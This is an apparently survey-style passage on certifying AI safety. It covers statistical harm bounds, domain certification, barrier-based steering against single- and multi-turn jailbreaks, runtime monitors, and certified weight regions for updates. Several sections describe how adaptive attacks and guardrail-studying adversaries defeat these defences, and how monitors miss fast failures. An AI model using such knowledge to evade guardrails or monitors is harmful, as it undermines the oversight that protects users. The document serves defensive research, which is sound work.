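Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, add a penalty during training to encourage stability. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the map's linear approximation there has absolute value below 1. Their program roughly estimates the largest absolute value and penalises high estimates. It uses the states the model passes through, because finding the fixed point would take too much computation. The penalty makes stability more likely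 but does not certify it. They applied it to Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, while also varying the number of loops during training. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With the stability penalty and varied loops | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

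Even the stabilised model got worse between four and eight loops. On four-digit addition, a much simpler task, the method kept accuracy at 100 percent at every number of loops tested.

### Why a settled answer can be wrong

A model can converge reliably to a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped model for puzzles, has several fixed points, some of which represent false solutions. The model stays at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that represent false solutions "spurious fixed points".

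Movahedi and colleagues' model solves 94.2 percent of a set of very hard sudokus. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report 91.4 percent for their model, but Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4 percent when they tried to reproduce that result.

Contraction would eliminate the extra fixed points, but if the remaining one is wrong, the model will give the same wrong answer from every starting state. With several fixed points, a restart might find the right one. A short program can check a finished sudoku against the rules, but there is often no such check for a command to delete a folder. The hidden state determines only the next token, so a looped model whose hidden state always settles can still write the same sentence forever.

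### How long a repetition loop lasts

When a model samples its tokens at random, a developer can calculate how likely it is to remain in a given loop. Farid derives a law for this from the *logit gap* Δ, the difference between the model's score for the token that continues the loop and its score for the best alternative. At low temperature T, the probability of leaving during one repetition is about

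m e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the smallest gap in the loop and m is the number of alternatives that share it. With one alternative and a gap of 4.2, the model leaves with a probability of about 1.5 percent per repetition at T = 1, and has an even chance of leaving within about 47 repetitions. At T = 0.5 the probability is about 0.02 percent, and an even chance takes about 3,100 repetitions.

The formula follows from the definition of softmax, so experiments mainly test how accurate the approximation is. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts by always choosing the most probable token, and 37 runs of each model ended in a loop. For about 20 loops per model, Farid estimated the gap from how the probability of escape changed with temperature. The estimates differed from the measured gaps by a median of 7 percent for GPT-2 and 6 percent for Pythia.

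The gap also grows as the loop continues. In GPT-2, its median rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the gap kept growing at a steady rate, then at any temperature the model would have a positive probability of never leaving the loop. But in most loops the gap appeared to level off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. If it does level off, the model is certain to escape eventually, but the average wait grows exponentially with Δ/T.

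Whether a loop is permanent in practice therefore depends on the length of the text. Once the gap has levelled off, the temperature at which the model has an even chance of staying for N repetitions is about

Δ / ln(mN / ln 2),

which falls slowly as N grows. For GPT-2 the measured median fell from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024. Larger models needed higher temperatures. For 16 repetitions, the median rose from 0.43 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 in one with a billion.

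A common sampling rule, *top-p* sampling, can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. With a gap of 4.2, one alternative and T = 1, the repeated token has a probability of 98.5 percent. If p is 0.9, the software discards the alternative, and if this happens at every step, the loop never ends. A proof that a model will escape must therefore include the sampling rule in the world model. It also needs the gaps for the specific loop, so, like the enclosure method, it doesn't cover unidentified loops.

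The three controllers described earlier did not beat the best fixed temperature because an output can leave a loop without returning to useful text. Raising the temperature cut the share of GPT-2 outputs that ended in exact loops from 68 to 6 percent at T = 0.3, but 94 percent of outputs were still repetitive. Deleting the loop eliminated exact loops at T = 0.5 but left 91 percent of outputs repetitive. Continuous adjustment produced coherent text in 21 to 83 percent of outputs, compared with 82 percent at a fixed temperature of 0.8.

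Farid's explanation is that the trap is in the text already written. This fits the result of raising the temperature, which leaves in place the copies of the phrase that widened the gap. It fits the result of the deletion method less well, because deletion removes those copies. The temperature in the deletion test may have been too low, since even at a fixed 0.6 fewer than a quarter of GPT-2's outputs were coherent. Farid suggests changing the model's state instead, for example by editing its stored record of the context or adding a vector to its hidden state.

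## Guarantees for language models

Ordinary sampling can produce any text, and sound bounds on transformers cover only small networks or small sets of inputs. Researchers have therefore certified narrower claims: that harm is rare for a given prompt, that no prompt makes a particular answer likely, that the model's hidden state stays within a learned boundary, or that the software around the model enforces a rule.

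### Counting harmful answers to one prompt

The earlier calculation for 299 clean prompts is a special case of the *Clopper-Pearson* method, published in 1934, which also works when some answers are harmful. For a 95 percent upper bound, it finds the harm rate p at which a developer would have exactly a 5 percent chance of seeing so few harmful answers. If the developer sends the same prompt 10,000 times and a checker flags no answer, this means

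(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so p is about 0.0003. A single harmful answer would have raised the bound to about 0.00047. If the true rate is above the bound, the developer has seen an unusually low count, which happens in at most 5 percent of such experiments. Some researchers compute an interval with a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, and its upper limit here is 0.00037.

The method assumes independent samples with the same harm rate. For a single prompt, the developer can ensure this by keeping the settings fixed and drawing fresh random numbers for every answer. The developer must also choose the number of samples in advance, because sampling until the bound looks good invalidates the guarantee. The bound limits only how often the checker flags an answer. If the checker misses half of all harmful answers, the true harm rate could be 0.0006.

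### Searching for harm instead of waiting for it

When no sample is harmful, the lower bound on the harm rate is zero, however many samples the developer draws. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get a positive lower bound by searching for harmful answers. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model assigns each branch a probability. If the first three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the probability that the model begins with those tokens is 0.0005. If the checker flags this beginning as harmful, the full 0.0005 counts toward the lower bound, because the specification treats every continuation of a harmful text as harmful.

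The probabilities of all the separate harmful branches found so far add up to a lower bound on the harm rate, since any branches the search missed could only increase the total. Unlike a 95 percent confidence bound, this bound does not have a 5 percent chance of error.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so the program uses a heuristic to choose where to search. It compares the model's hidden states on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, then gives priority to probable texts whose hidden states resemble those of the harmful examples. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the search will find less of it, but the bound will still be sound.

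In one test, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, received a dangerous request at temperature 1. Using about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put the harm rate between 0 and 5.2 percent. With the same number of tokens, the search proved a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 2.4 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1, and the search found no harmful answers at temperature 0.2.

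A lower bound can refute a claim of safety but can't establish one. The Llama model's harm rate for this prompt is at least 1 in 10 million, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 or higher. The checker counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so it would flag a refusal that mentioned one of them and miss a harmful answer that used other words. The bound applies only to the sampling rule in the test, which kept the ten most probable tokens at each step.

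### From one prompt to an adversary

A bound for one prompt implies nothing about another, even if the two differ by a single word. Testing many random prompts doesn't solve this, because it bounds only the average harm rate. Suppose that 1 prompt in a million always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. A developer who tests 10,000 random prompts has a 99 percent chance of seeing no harm and will correctly conclude that the average rate is below 0.0003, but an adversary who finds one of the harmful prompts can use it to get a harmful answer every time.

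If the average harm rate is at most 0.0003, then at most 0.06 percent of prompts can have a harm rate of 50 percent or more, but adversaries look for those prompts.

Guardrails, programs that screen a model's inputs for attacks, have the same limitation. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model as the guardrail and a second program to propose many candidate instructions for it. The developer tests the candidates on a fresh set of labelled attacks and uses Clopper-Pearson to bound the share of attacks each one misses. Because some candidates will look good by luck, the method divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all of them. With 100 candidates, a perfect score on 10,000 attacks gives a bound of 0.00076, compared with 0.0003 for a single candidate. The bound applies to new attacks from the same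 source as the test attacks, but not to attacks that someone designs after studying the guardrail.

A bound that covers an adversary has to hold for the worst prompt in some set. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detection for altered versions of known harmful prompts. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and measures how often a detector flags them. A small edit to the prompt only slightly changes which copies are likely, so if the detector flags enough copies of the original, it must also flag at least a minimum share of the copies of any version within a limited number of edits.

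This took 1 million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments ran for about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Each certificate has a 1 percent chance of error, so the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 50 percent. No certificate covers a harmful request that isn't a close variant of one of the 50 prompts.

### Bounding an answer for every prompt

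*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a language model gives a particular answer, and the bound holds for every possible prompt. Its example is a health service whose chatbot should answer only medical questions. The method, VALID, pairs the main language model with a much smaller one, the *guide*, which is trained only on medical text and is never given the user's prompt.

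Write L(y|x) for the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, G(y) for the probability that the guide writes y, and N for the number of tokens in y. The software draws an answer from the main model and releases it only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ G(y),

where k controls how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the software draws another, and after T failures it declines to respond.

To derive the guarantee, take any answer and any prompt. If the answer fails the test for that prompt, the software never releases it. If it passes, the probability of drawing it on a given try is L(y|x), which is at most 2ᵏᴺ G(y) because the answer passed. There are at most T tries, so the probability of releasing y is at most

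T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this expression, so the bound holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones. The main model does not appear in it either, so a developer can retrain or replace that model without losing the certificate, as long as the guide and the settings stay the same.

For example, suppose the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is medical and 0.01 if off-topic. With k = 2, the main model's probability for the whole answer may be at most 4¹⁰ times the guide's. The medical answer passes because the ratio is 2¹⁰, while the off-topic answer fails because the ratio is 10¹⁰. An adversary could look for a prompt that lowers the main model's probability enough for the off-topic answer to pass, but with one try, the software would release that answer with a probability of at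 most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, computer science news and Shakespeare's plays. When they set k so that the filter rejected 10 percent of on-topic answers, 95 percent of the off-topic test answers in each domain had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰.

Stricter bounds make the system less useful. On PubMedQA, a medical test, the main model scored 73.4 percent without the filter. When the bound for every off-topic answer on a test list had to be at most 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7 percent, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7 percent. A question counted only if the main model answered it correctly and the filter accepted the correct written answer.

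A bound on the probability of each off-topic answer does not limit the total probability that a chatbot goes off-topic. If there are 10¹⁴ possible off-topic answers and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁴, the bounds add up to 1, so the chatbot could still go off-topic every time. Emde and colleagues call the total probability intractable.

They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one listed off-topic answer per year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is enough if the list has only one answer, but with 1,000 answers it would allow about 300 off-topic answers a year.

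An answer can also be on topic but wrong. The guide may be unable to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so a wrong dose could pass the test. Because the guide isn't given the question, it can accept an answer that is bad only in context. Emde and colleagues' example is "Once a year", which is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns but not to one about showering.

### Barriers on hidden states

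A barrier function constrains every step, so it could in principle keep a whole answer safe. In *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the state is the vector of numbers at one layer of the model. This vector changes with each new token. Tran and colleagues collected these vectors from answers labelled safe or unsafe. Every token in an unsafe answer counted as unsafe, even if harmless on its own. They trained small neural networks so that all of them output nonnegative values for vectors from safe answers, and at least one outputs a negative value for each vector from an unsafe answer. A smooth formula combines the networks into a single function b, which is nonnegative only if all their outputs are.

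The software computes b at each token during generation. If b is negative, it makes the smallest change to the vector's movement that satisfies a barrier condition, under which b should rise at a minimum rate.

Tran and colleagues prove that, after this correction, a state inside the learned safe region stays there and a state outside moves towards it. The proof assumes a simple local model in which the correction alone determines the next hidden state. In the real system, the next hidden state also depends on the sampled token and the model's other layers. Even in the simple model, recovery can be slow. At the steering strength used in the main experiments, the condition guarantees only that the violation shrinks by about 1 percent per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

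The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The standard attacks use nine methods that were also used to produce training examples, but the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack searches for weaknesses in the defended model.

| Model | Standard, undefended | Standard, with BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53.0 |
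| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

The same theorem applies to all four models, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them at rates from 1.6 to 53 percent. A proof about the learned function b therefore does not prove that the text is safe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on b capturing the intended property and is not a worst-case guarantee for text.

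Most scores for general knowledge and school mathematics changed little, but Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. Much stronger steering cut the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7 percent, but raised the share of prompts it refused in a test with harmless requests from 28 to 77 percent.

### Barriers for whole conversations

Some attacks approach a harmful request gradually over several messages. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) summarise the conversation so far as a state, a list of 768 numbers that is updated at each turn. One neural network predicts how the user's next message will change this state, and another predicts whether the reply will be unsafe. If the predicted risk is too high, a filter blocks the message before it reaches the language model.

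A state is inside the learned safe region if the second network predicts a safe reply to every plausible next message. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the state is in this region and every plausible message leads to another state in it. The theorem depends on both networks being accurate. It also requires checking every plausible message, which nobody can do. For training, Hu and colleagues assume that messages from known attack methods are the worst possible. In use, the filter examines only the message the user sends.

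If these premises held for real conversations, no attack would succeed. Against GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rates of three attack methods from 60, 56.5 and 72.5 percent to 3.5, 26 and 32.5 percent. Some attacks still succeeded, so at least one premise must be false. One possible reason is that the networks learned from conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, so the world model describes a different system.

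The filter also blocked many harmless messages. At the same strictness, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66.0 to 46.7 percent. A less strict setting kept the score at 64.5 percent, but more attacks succeeded.

### Detecting when a barrier no longer fits

A learned barrier may be wrong from the start or stop fitting when the system or its surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the barrier while the system runs. They use a type of certificate for random systems that requires the average of B not to rise from one step to the next.

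The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at each step that B will rise. The gambler's balance is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (new B − old B),

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler chooses λ from past observations only and keeps it small enough that the balance can't become negative. If the barrier condition holds, B does not rise on average, so the gambler has no advantage. By Ville's inequality, the balance then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching £20. The monitor raises an alarm if it does. The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning that the developer can check the balance after every step and stop at any time, unlike with Clopper-Pearson.

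An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not predict that the system will become unsafe. In one simulation with an added disturbance, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region.

A system can also leave the safe region without an alarm. Suppose B starts at 0.1, rises steadily and equals 1 at the edge of the region. The limit on λ prevents the balance from growing faster than B in percentage terms, so the balance is at most £10 when the system leaves. The test is still correct, because a valid certificate that starts at 0.1 allows up to 10 percent of runs to leave the region, and a single exit is therefore too little evidence to reject the certificate at the 5 percent level.

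The monitor's *detection delay* is the time it needs to gather enough evidence. Cao, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this delay in 180 runs of a robot arm controlled by a neural network, with faults such as rotated movement commands. The arm stopped when the monitor raised an alarm. They tried three alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the safe region |
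|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| High at first, then falling | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Low at first, then rising | 27% | 10.6% |

The developer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. In some runs the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. Stopping the arm also did not increase the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, which was 5.6 percent with the fastest alarm and 6.7 percent without the monitor.

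The experiments did not include a chat model. Applying the test to one would require a barrier whose average should not rise, and neither BarrierSteer nor the conversation filter provides one. How much the delay matters would depend on how the software uses the model's output. If the software holds back the text until the check is complete, a delay of 40 tokens may do no harm. But if an agent issues a command at token 20 to delete the backups and the software runs it immediately, an alarm at token 40 is too late.

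### Proofs about the code around the model

An agent can delete the backups only through software that carries out its commands. This software is ordinary code, so developers can prove things about it without analysing the model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does this in Lean. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small program checks a stated condition before carrying out the action. For the backups, the condition might be that the action doesn't affect any file in the backup folder. The proof shows that if the condition holds before the action, another stated condition holds afterwards, and it links these steps over a series of actions.

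Koomullil tested such a program on a small file system by inserting unsafe actions. The program blocked 67 percent of them, short of the 95 percent target but more than the 28 percent blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It didn't block any legitimate deletions. The proofs still held, because Koomullil's conditions did not rule out the unsafe actions that got through. The program's log showed which conditions were missing.

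Proofs about text depend more on judgements that Lean cannot check. In one of Koomullil's designs, a program splits an answer into claims and blocks the answer if retrieved documents contradict too many of them. Lean can prove that the program applies this rule correctly, but a learned model decides which claims the documents contradict. A false answer can also pass if the documents are wrong. In a test, the program caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of acceptable answers.

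Koomullil identifies five assumptions of this kind that remain even when every proof is complete:

- Rewordings that the system treats as equivalent have the same meaning.
- Judgements about whether a document supports or contradicts a claim are correct.
- The list of claims captures the whole answer.
- Confidence scores for reasoning steps are not too high.
- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

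*PerMIT* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to the long-term memory of language-model agents, which an attacker might try to corrupt. Its main integrity theorems hold for any strategy the agent might follow, so retraining the model does not invalidate them. Lean has checked these theorems for a single-user version of the software, but it has not checked the protocol for sharing trust among many users or the paper's probability bounds.

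## Updates confined to a set of parameters approved in advance

Most certificates for a neural network apply to one set of weights, so they lapse when training changes those weights. A developer can avoid this by certifying a region of weights beforehand and allowing any training that ends inside it. This lets the developer approve every version of the system that such training might produce before knowing what the training data will be.

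Showing that every set of weights in the region meets the specification requires a proof about the network. A few lines of code are enough to keep training inside the region, because the developer controls the training program and can move the weights back whenever an update takes them outside it.

### The definitions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give the idea a precise form. Write θ for the current weights and φ(θ, x, y) for a penalty that measures how badly the model handles input x when the right answer is y. The simplest penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update mechanism M takes the weights and a new data set D′ and returns a change to the weights. It is a *δ-safe update mechanism* if, for every possible D′,

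E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the inputs and answers of the old task. With δ = 0.1, the updated model is right on at least 90 percent of the old task, even if an attacker chose the new data.

The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything, so a mechanism that never changes the weights qualifies if the original weights meet the limit.

A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one and whose members all keep the average penalty at or below δ. "Invariant" means that this property holds throughout the set; training may still leave it. A mechanism whose results always lie in such a domain is δ-safe. The current weights form a domain by themselves but allow no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest domain they can certify.

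### Computing a box and staying in it

Finding the largest domain of any shape is intractable, so their method uses boxes:

1. The developer trains the model on the first task as usual.
2. A program places an interval around each weight. Together the intervals form a box that contains the trained weights.
3. For each example in a sample from the task, bound propagation computes limits on the outputs that hold for every set of weights in the box. The program counts an example as correct only if the right answer wins in the worst case.
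4. The program widens the intervals while keeping the share of correct examples above the required minimum.
5. During training on the next task, the software checks every update. If a weight has left its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest end.
6. After that task, the program computes a box for it too and keeps only the overlap with the earlier box.

Widening the box is a constrained optimisation problem. The program adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase the box's size and raises a penalty when the worst-case error is too high. Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the right answer, while the final certificate uses accuracy.

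The largest box is not always the most useful, because a box can grow by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output while the weights that matter for the next task stay almost fixed. In one experiment, the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and let training use any of them.

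### An example with one weight

Suppose a filter gives each command a danger score x between 0 and 1 and blocks the command if wx is at least 1, where w is a parameter that training has set to 2. The old task has two test commands, a harmful one with x = 0.8 and a harmless one with x = 0.4. The filter correctly blocks the first, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and allows the second, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

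Every filter in the box [1.25, 2.4] blocks the harmful command, for which wx lies between 1 and 1.92, and allows the harmless one, for which wx lies between 0.5 and 0.96. If training on new data gives w = 3, at which the filter would block the harmless command, the software sets w to 2.4 instead.

Suppose the next task adds a harmful command with x = 0.9 and a harmless one with x = 0.5, and training on it ends at w = 1.8. The box [1.2, 1.9] is safe for the new commands, and its overlap with the first box is [1.25, 1.9]. Each further task can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If the current weights meet every task's requirement, they remain inside the overlap, so in the worst case the filter stops learning but does not become unsafe.

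The method can also be too cautious when the specification allows mistakes. In the box [1, 3], some filters fail on the harmful command and others fail on the harmless one, so the program counts both examples as wrong and certifies a minimum accuracy of zero. But no filter in the box fails on both, so the true minimum is 50 percent.

### From a sample to the whole task

The definition concerns all inputs of the old task, but the developer can check only a sample. For a penalty between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of

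√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of independent examples and β is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and a 5 percent chance of error, the correction is 0.039. To guarantee 90 percent accuracy on the whole task, the developer therefore has to certify 93.9 percent on the sample. One correction covers all the weights in the box, because the count already assumes the worst weights for each example.

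This reasoning holds only if the examples played no part in choosing the box, since otherwise the program may have fitted the box to their peculiarities. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out of training, but their pseudocode computes each box from the data that trained the model. A strict certificate would need a final check on fresh examples.

Saving several boxes also requires a larger statistical correction. In the language experiments, the default settings allow up to 35 saved boxes per model. For all 35 certificates to hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence, the correction for 1,000 examples rises to 0.057.

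### Certified minimum and measured accuracy

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a network learns one after another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and allowed all its weights to move within the box. When the network was given the number of the pair, every method they tried learned the new digits without forgetting the old ones. Accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the harder versions, where the network had to identify any digit seen so far or classify it as odd or even without being given the pair number.

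On average, the boxed network performed about as well as networks trained with methods that offer no guarantee, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights. Its performance also had a certified minimum that would hold under any future training. InterContiNet, an earlier method with guarantees, starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until they are safe, which often left them with almost no width.

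Split-CIFAR-10 does the same with five pairs of photographed objects and a much larger network, ResNet18. After the first task, only the classifier at the end of the network could change. When the network had to tell animals from vehicles across all the pairs, its measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy. A developer who relied only on the certificate would therefore underestimate the trained model's accuracy.

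The other two experiments involve language models, but the updates don't change the language models themselves. In the hate speech experiment, five models converted comments into embeddings, and a single linear layer learned to classify them on the Jigsaw data set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a box for that layer and then trained the layer on five other data sets. Every combination of model and data set had a non-trivial certified minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, and the measured accuracy was higher. Keeping the layer inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

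For sentiment analysis, the linear layer was trained on English text and then on other languages. Its accuracy on the new languages was similar to that of EWC, and the certified minimum for English was again non-trivial. This is a favourable case because the bounds for each example are exact with fixed embeddings and one linear layer. The results do not show that the method would work for the billions of weights inside the language models.

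A box can protect the old task and still leave too little room to learn the new one. In a test with two pairs of digits, the ordinary box allowed only 20 percent accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73 percent when the program had a few examples of the second pair in advance and held fixed the 82.5 percent of weights that mattered least for that pair. The examples affected only the shape of the box, so the guarantee still held for any new data. Without advance examples, the best accuracy was about 39 percent. All of these results varied widely between runs.

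Stored examples of old tasks also helped, because the program could use them to compute a new box around the current weights when learning stalled. With up to 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed a standard technique for learning with stored data on the hardest version of Split-MNIST. But each new box is a new approval. The program drew 200 examples per task for each new box, and a sample of that size would require a correction of 0.087 at 95 percent confidence.

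Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box, compared with 15 to 20 seconds for methods without guarantees.

### Why the boxes shrink in deep networks

In every layer after the first, both the weights and the inputs are intervals. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) bounds the product of one weight and one input by multiplying each end of one interval by each end of the other and taking the smallest and largest of the four results. If both intervals are [0.9, 1.1], the product lies in [0.81, 1.21].

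The range of possible outputs widens with every layer. In a chain of ten layers, each with one weight in [0.9, 1.1], an input of 1 can produce any output from 0.35 to 2.59. To keep the output within 10 percent of 1, each weight can move from 1 by slightly less than 0.01, about a tenth of what a single layer would allow.

Wider layers make the problem worse. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and each weight can move by up to 0.01, the sum can change by 10. If the weights changed independently and at random within that limit, the sum would typically move by about 0.2, but the certificate has to cover the case in which all 1,000 weights move in the worst direction.

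Changes in the early layers pass through all the later ones, so the search tends to give early weights very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers become effectively frozen and only the last few can learn.

Tighter bounds would help, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the linear bounds used by tools such as α,β-CROWN to networks whose weights are intervals. The extension has to handle weights whose interval includes zero. Multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one, so when a weight could have either sign, it is unclear which bound to use.

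### Average accuracy is a weak substitute for safety

Suppose the old task consists of 1,000 commands, ten of which would delete the backups. A filter that allows all ten but handles the other 990 correctly is 99 percent accurate, so a certificate that guarantees 95 percent accuracy would cover it.

The language experiments partly avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. The filter above would score only 50 percent. But a filter can still score well on balanced accuracy while missing a rare kind of harmful command.

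A stricter specification covers each critical input separately. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation* approves a region of weights only if the right class beats every other class by a fixed margin on all permitted inputs. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) bounds how much the loss on a particular input can differ between any two models in a region. A developer could use either kind of bound to require that every filter in the box block all ten commands.

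*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the stricter approach to agents that learn by trial and error. The method lists every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and requires the agent to choose a safe action in each. If every such state has a safe action, the agent never enters an unsafe state from a safe one.

Computing the box requires a condition that changes smoothly with the weights. In a state with k safe actions, the condition is that the agent gives those actions a total probability above k/(k + 1). With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 3/4, so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has less than 1/4. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore take a safe one.

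Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then trained on another with different holes. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training on the new map | Critical states with a safe choice, old map | Episodes without a fall, old map | Goal reached, old map | Goal reached, new map |
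|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

With unrestricted training, the agent chose safely in 88 percent of the critical states but fell in 90 percent of episodes, because a single unsafe choice on its usual route was enough to make it fall. On larger maps, the agent whose updates were confined to the approved set remained perfectly safe on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one.

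The guarantee covers only the old map, so the agent can still fall into the new map's holes while it learns. The method also requires a finite list of states and an agent that never picks actions at random. A language model that samples its text meets neither condition, but a developer could apply the method to a small component that chooses among a few permitted actions.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

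Regulators face a similar problem when a product keeps changing after approval. In the United States, makers of medical devices can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and installing them. The agency reviews the plan as part of the marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

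This final guidance dates from August 2025. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes an earlier final version from December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties. Some changes still require a new application.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present the FDA's approach as an application of their method because that approach requires evidence of safety before an update. But the FDA approves a description of the changes and a way of testing them, so the manufacturer still has to validate each new version after training. With a certified box, the manufacturer would know in advance that every version in it meets the stated minimum. The guidance calls for validation and an assessment of impact, not a formal proof, though a manufacturer could include one in the plan.

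The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The rule covers changes to both the system and its performance. A box of approved parameter values with a certified minimum accuracy would describe both kinds of change precisely.

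The Act requires documentation demonstrating compliance, but not a formal proof. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended another paragraph of Article 43 but left this rule unchanged. It also postponed the requirements checked in the assessment, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

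Aviation regulators have so far dealt mainly with models that stop learning before approval. For these models, the approved set contains only one parameter setting, and any later update needs its own evidence.

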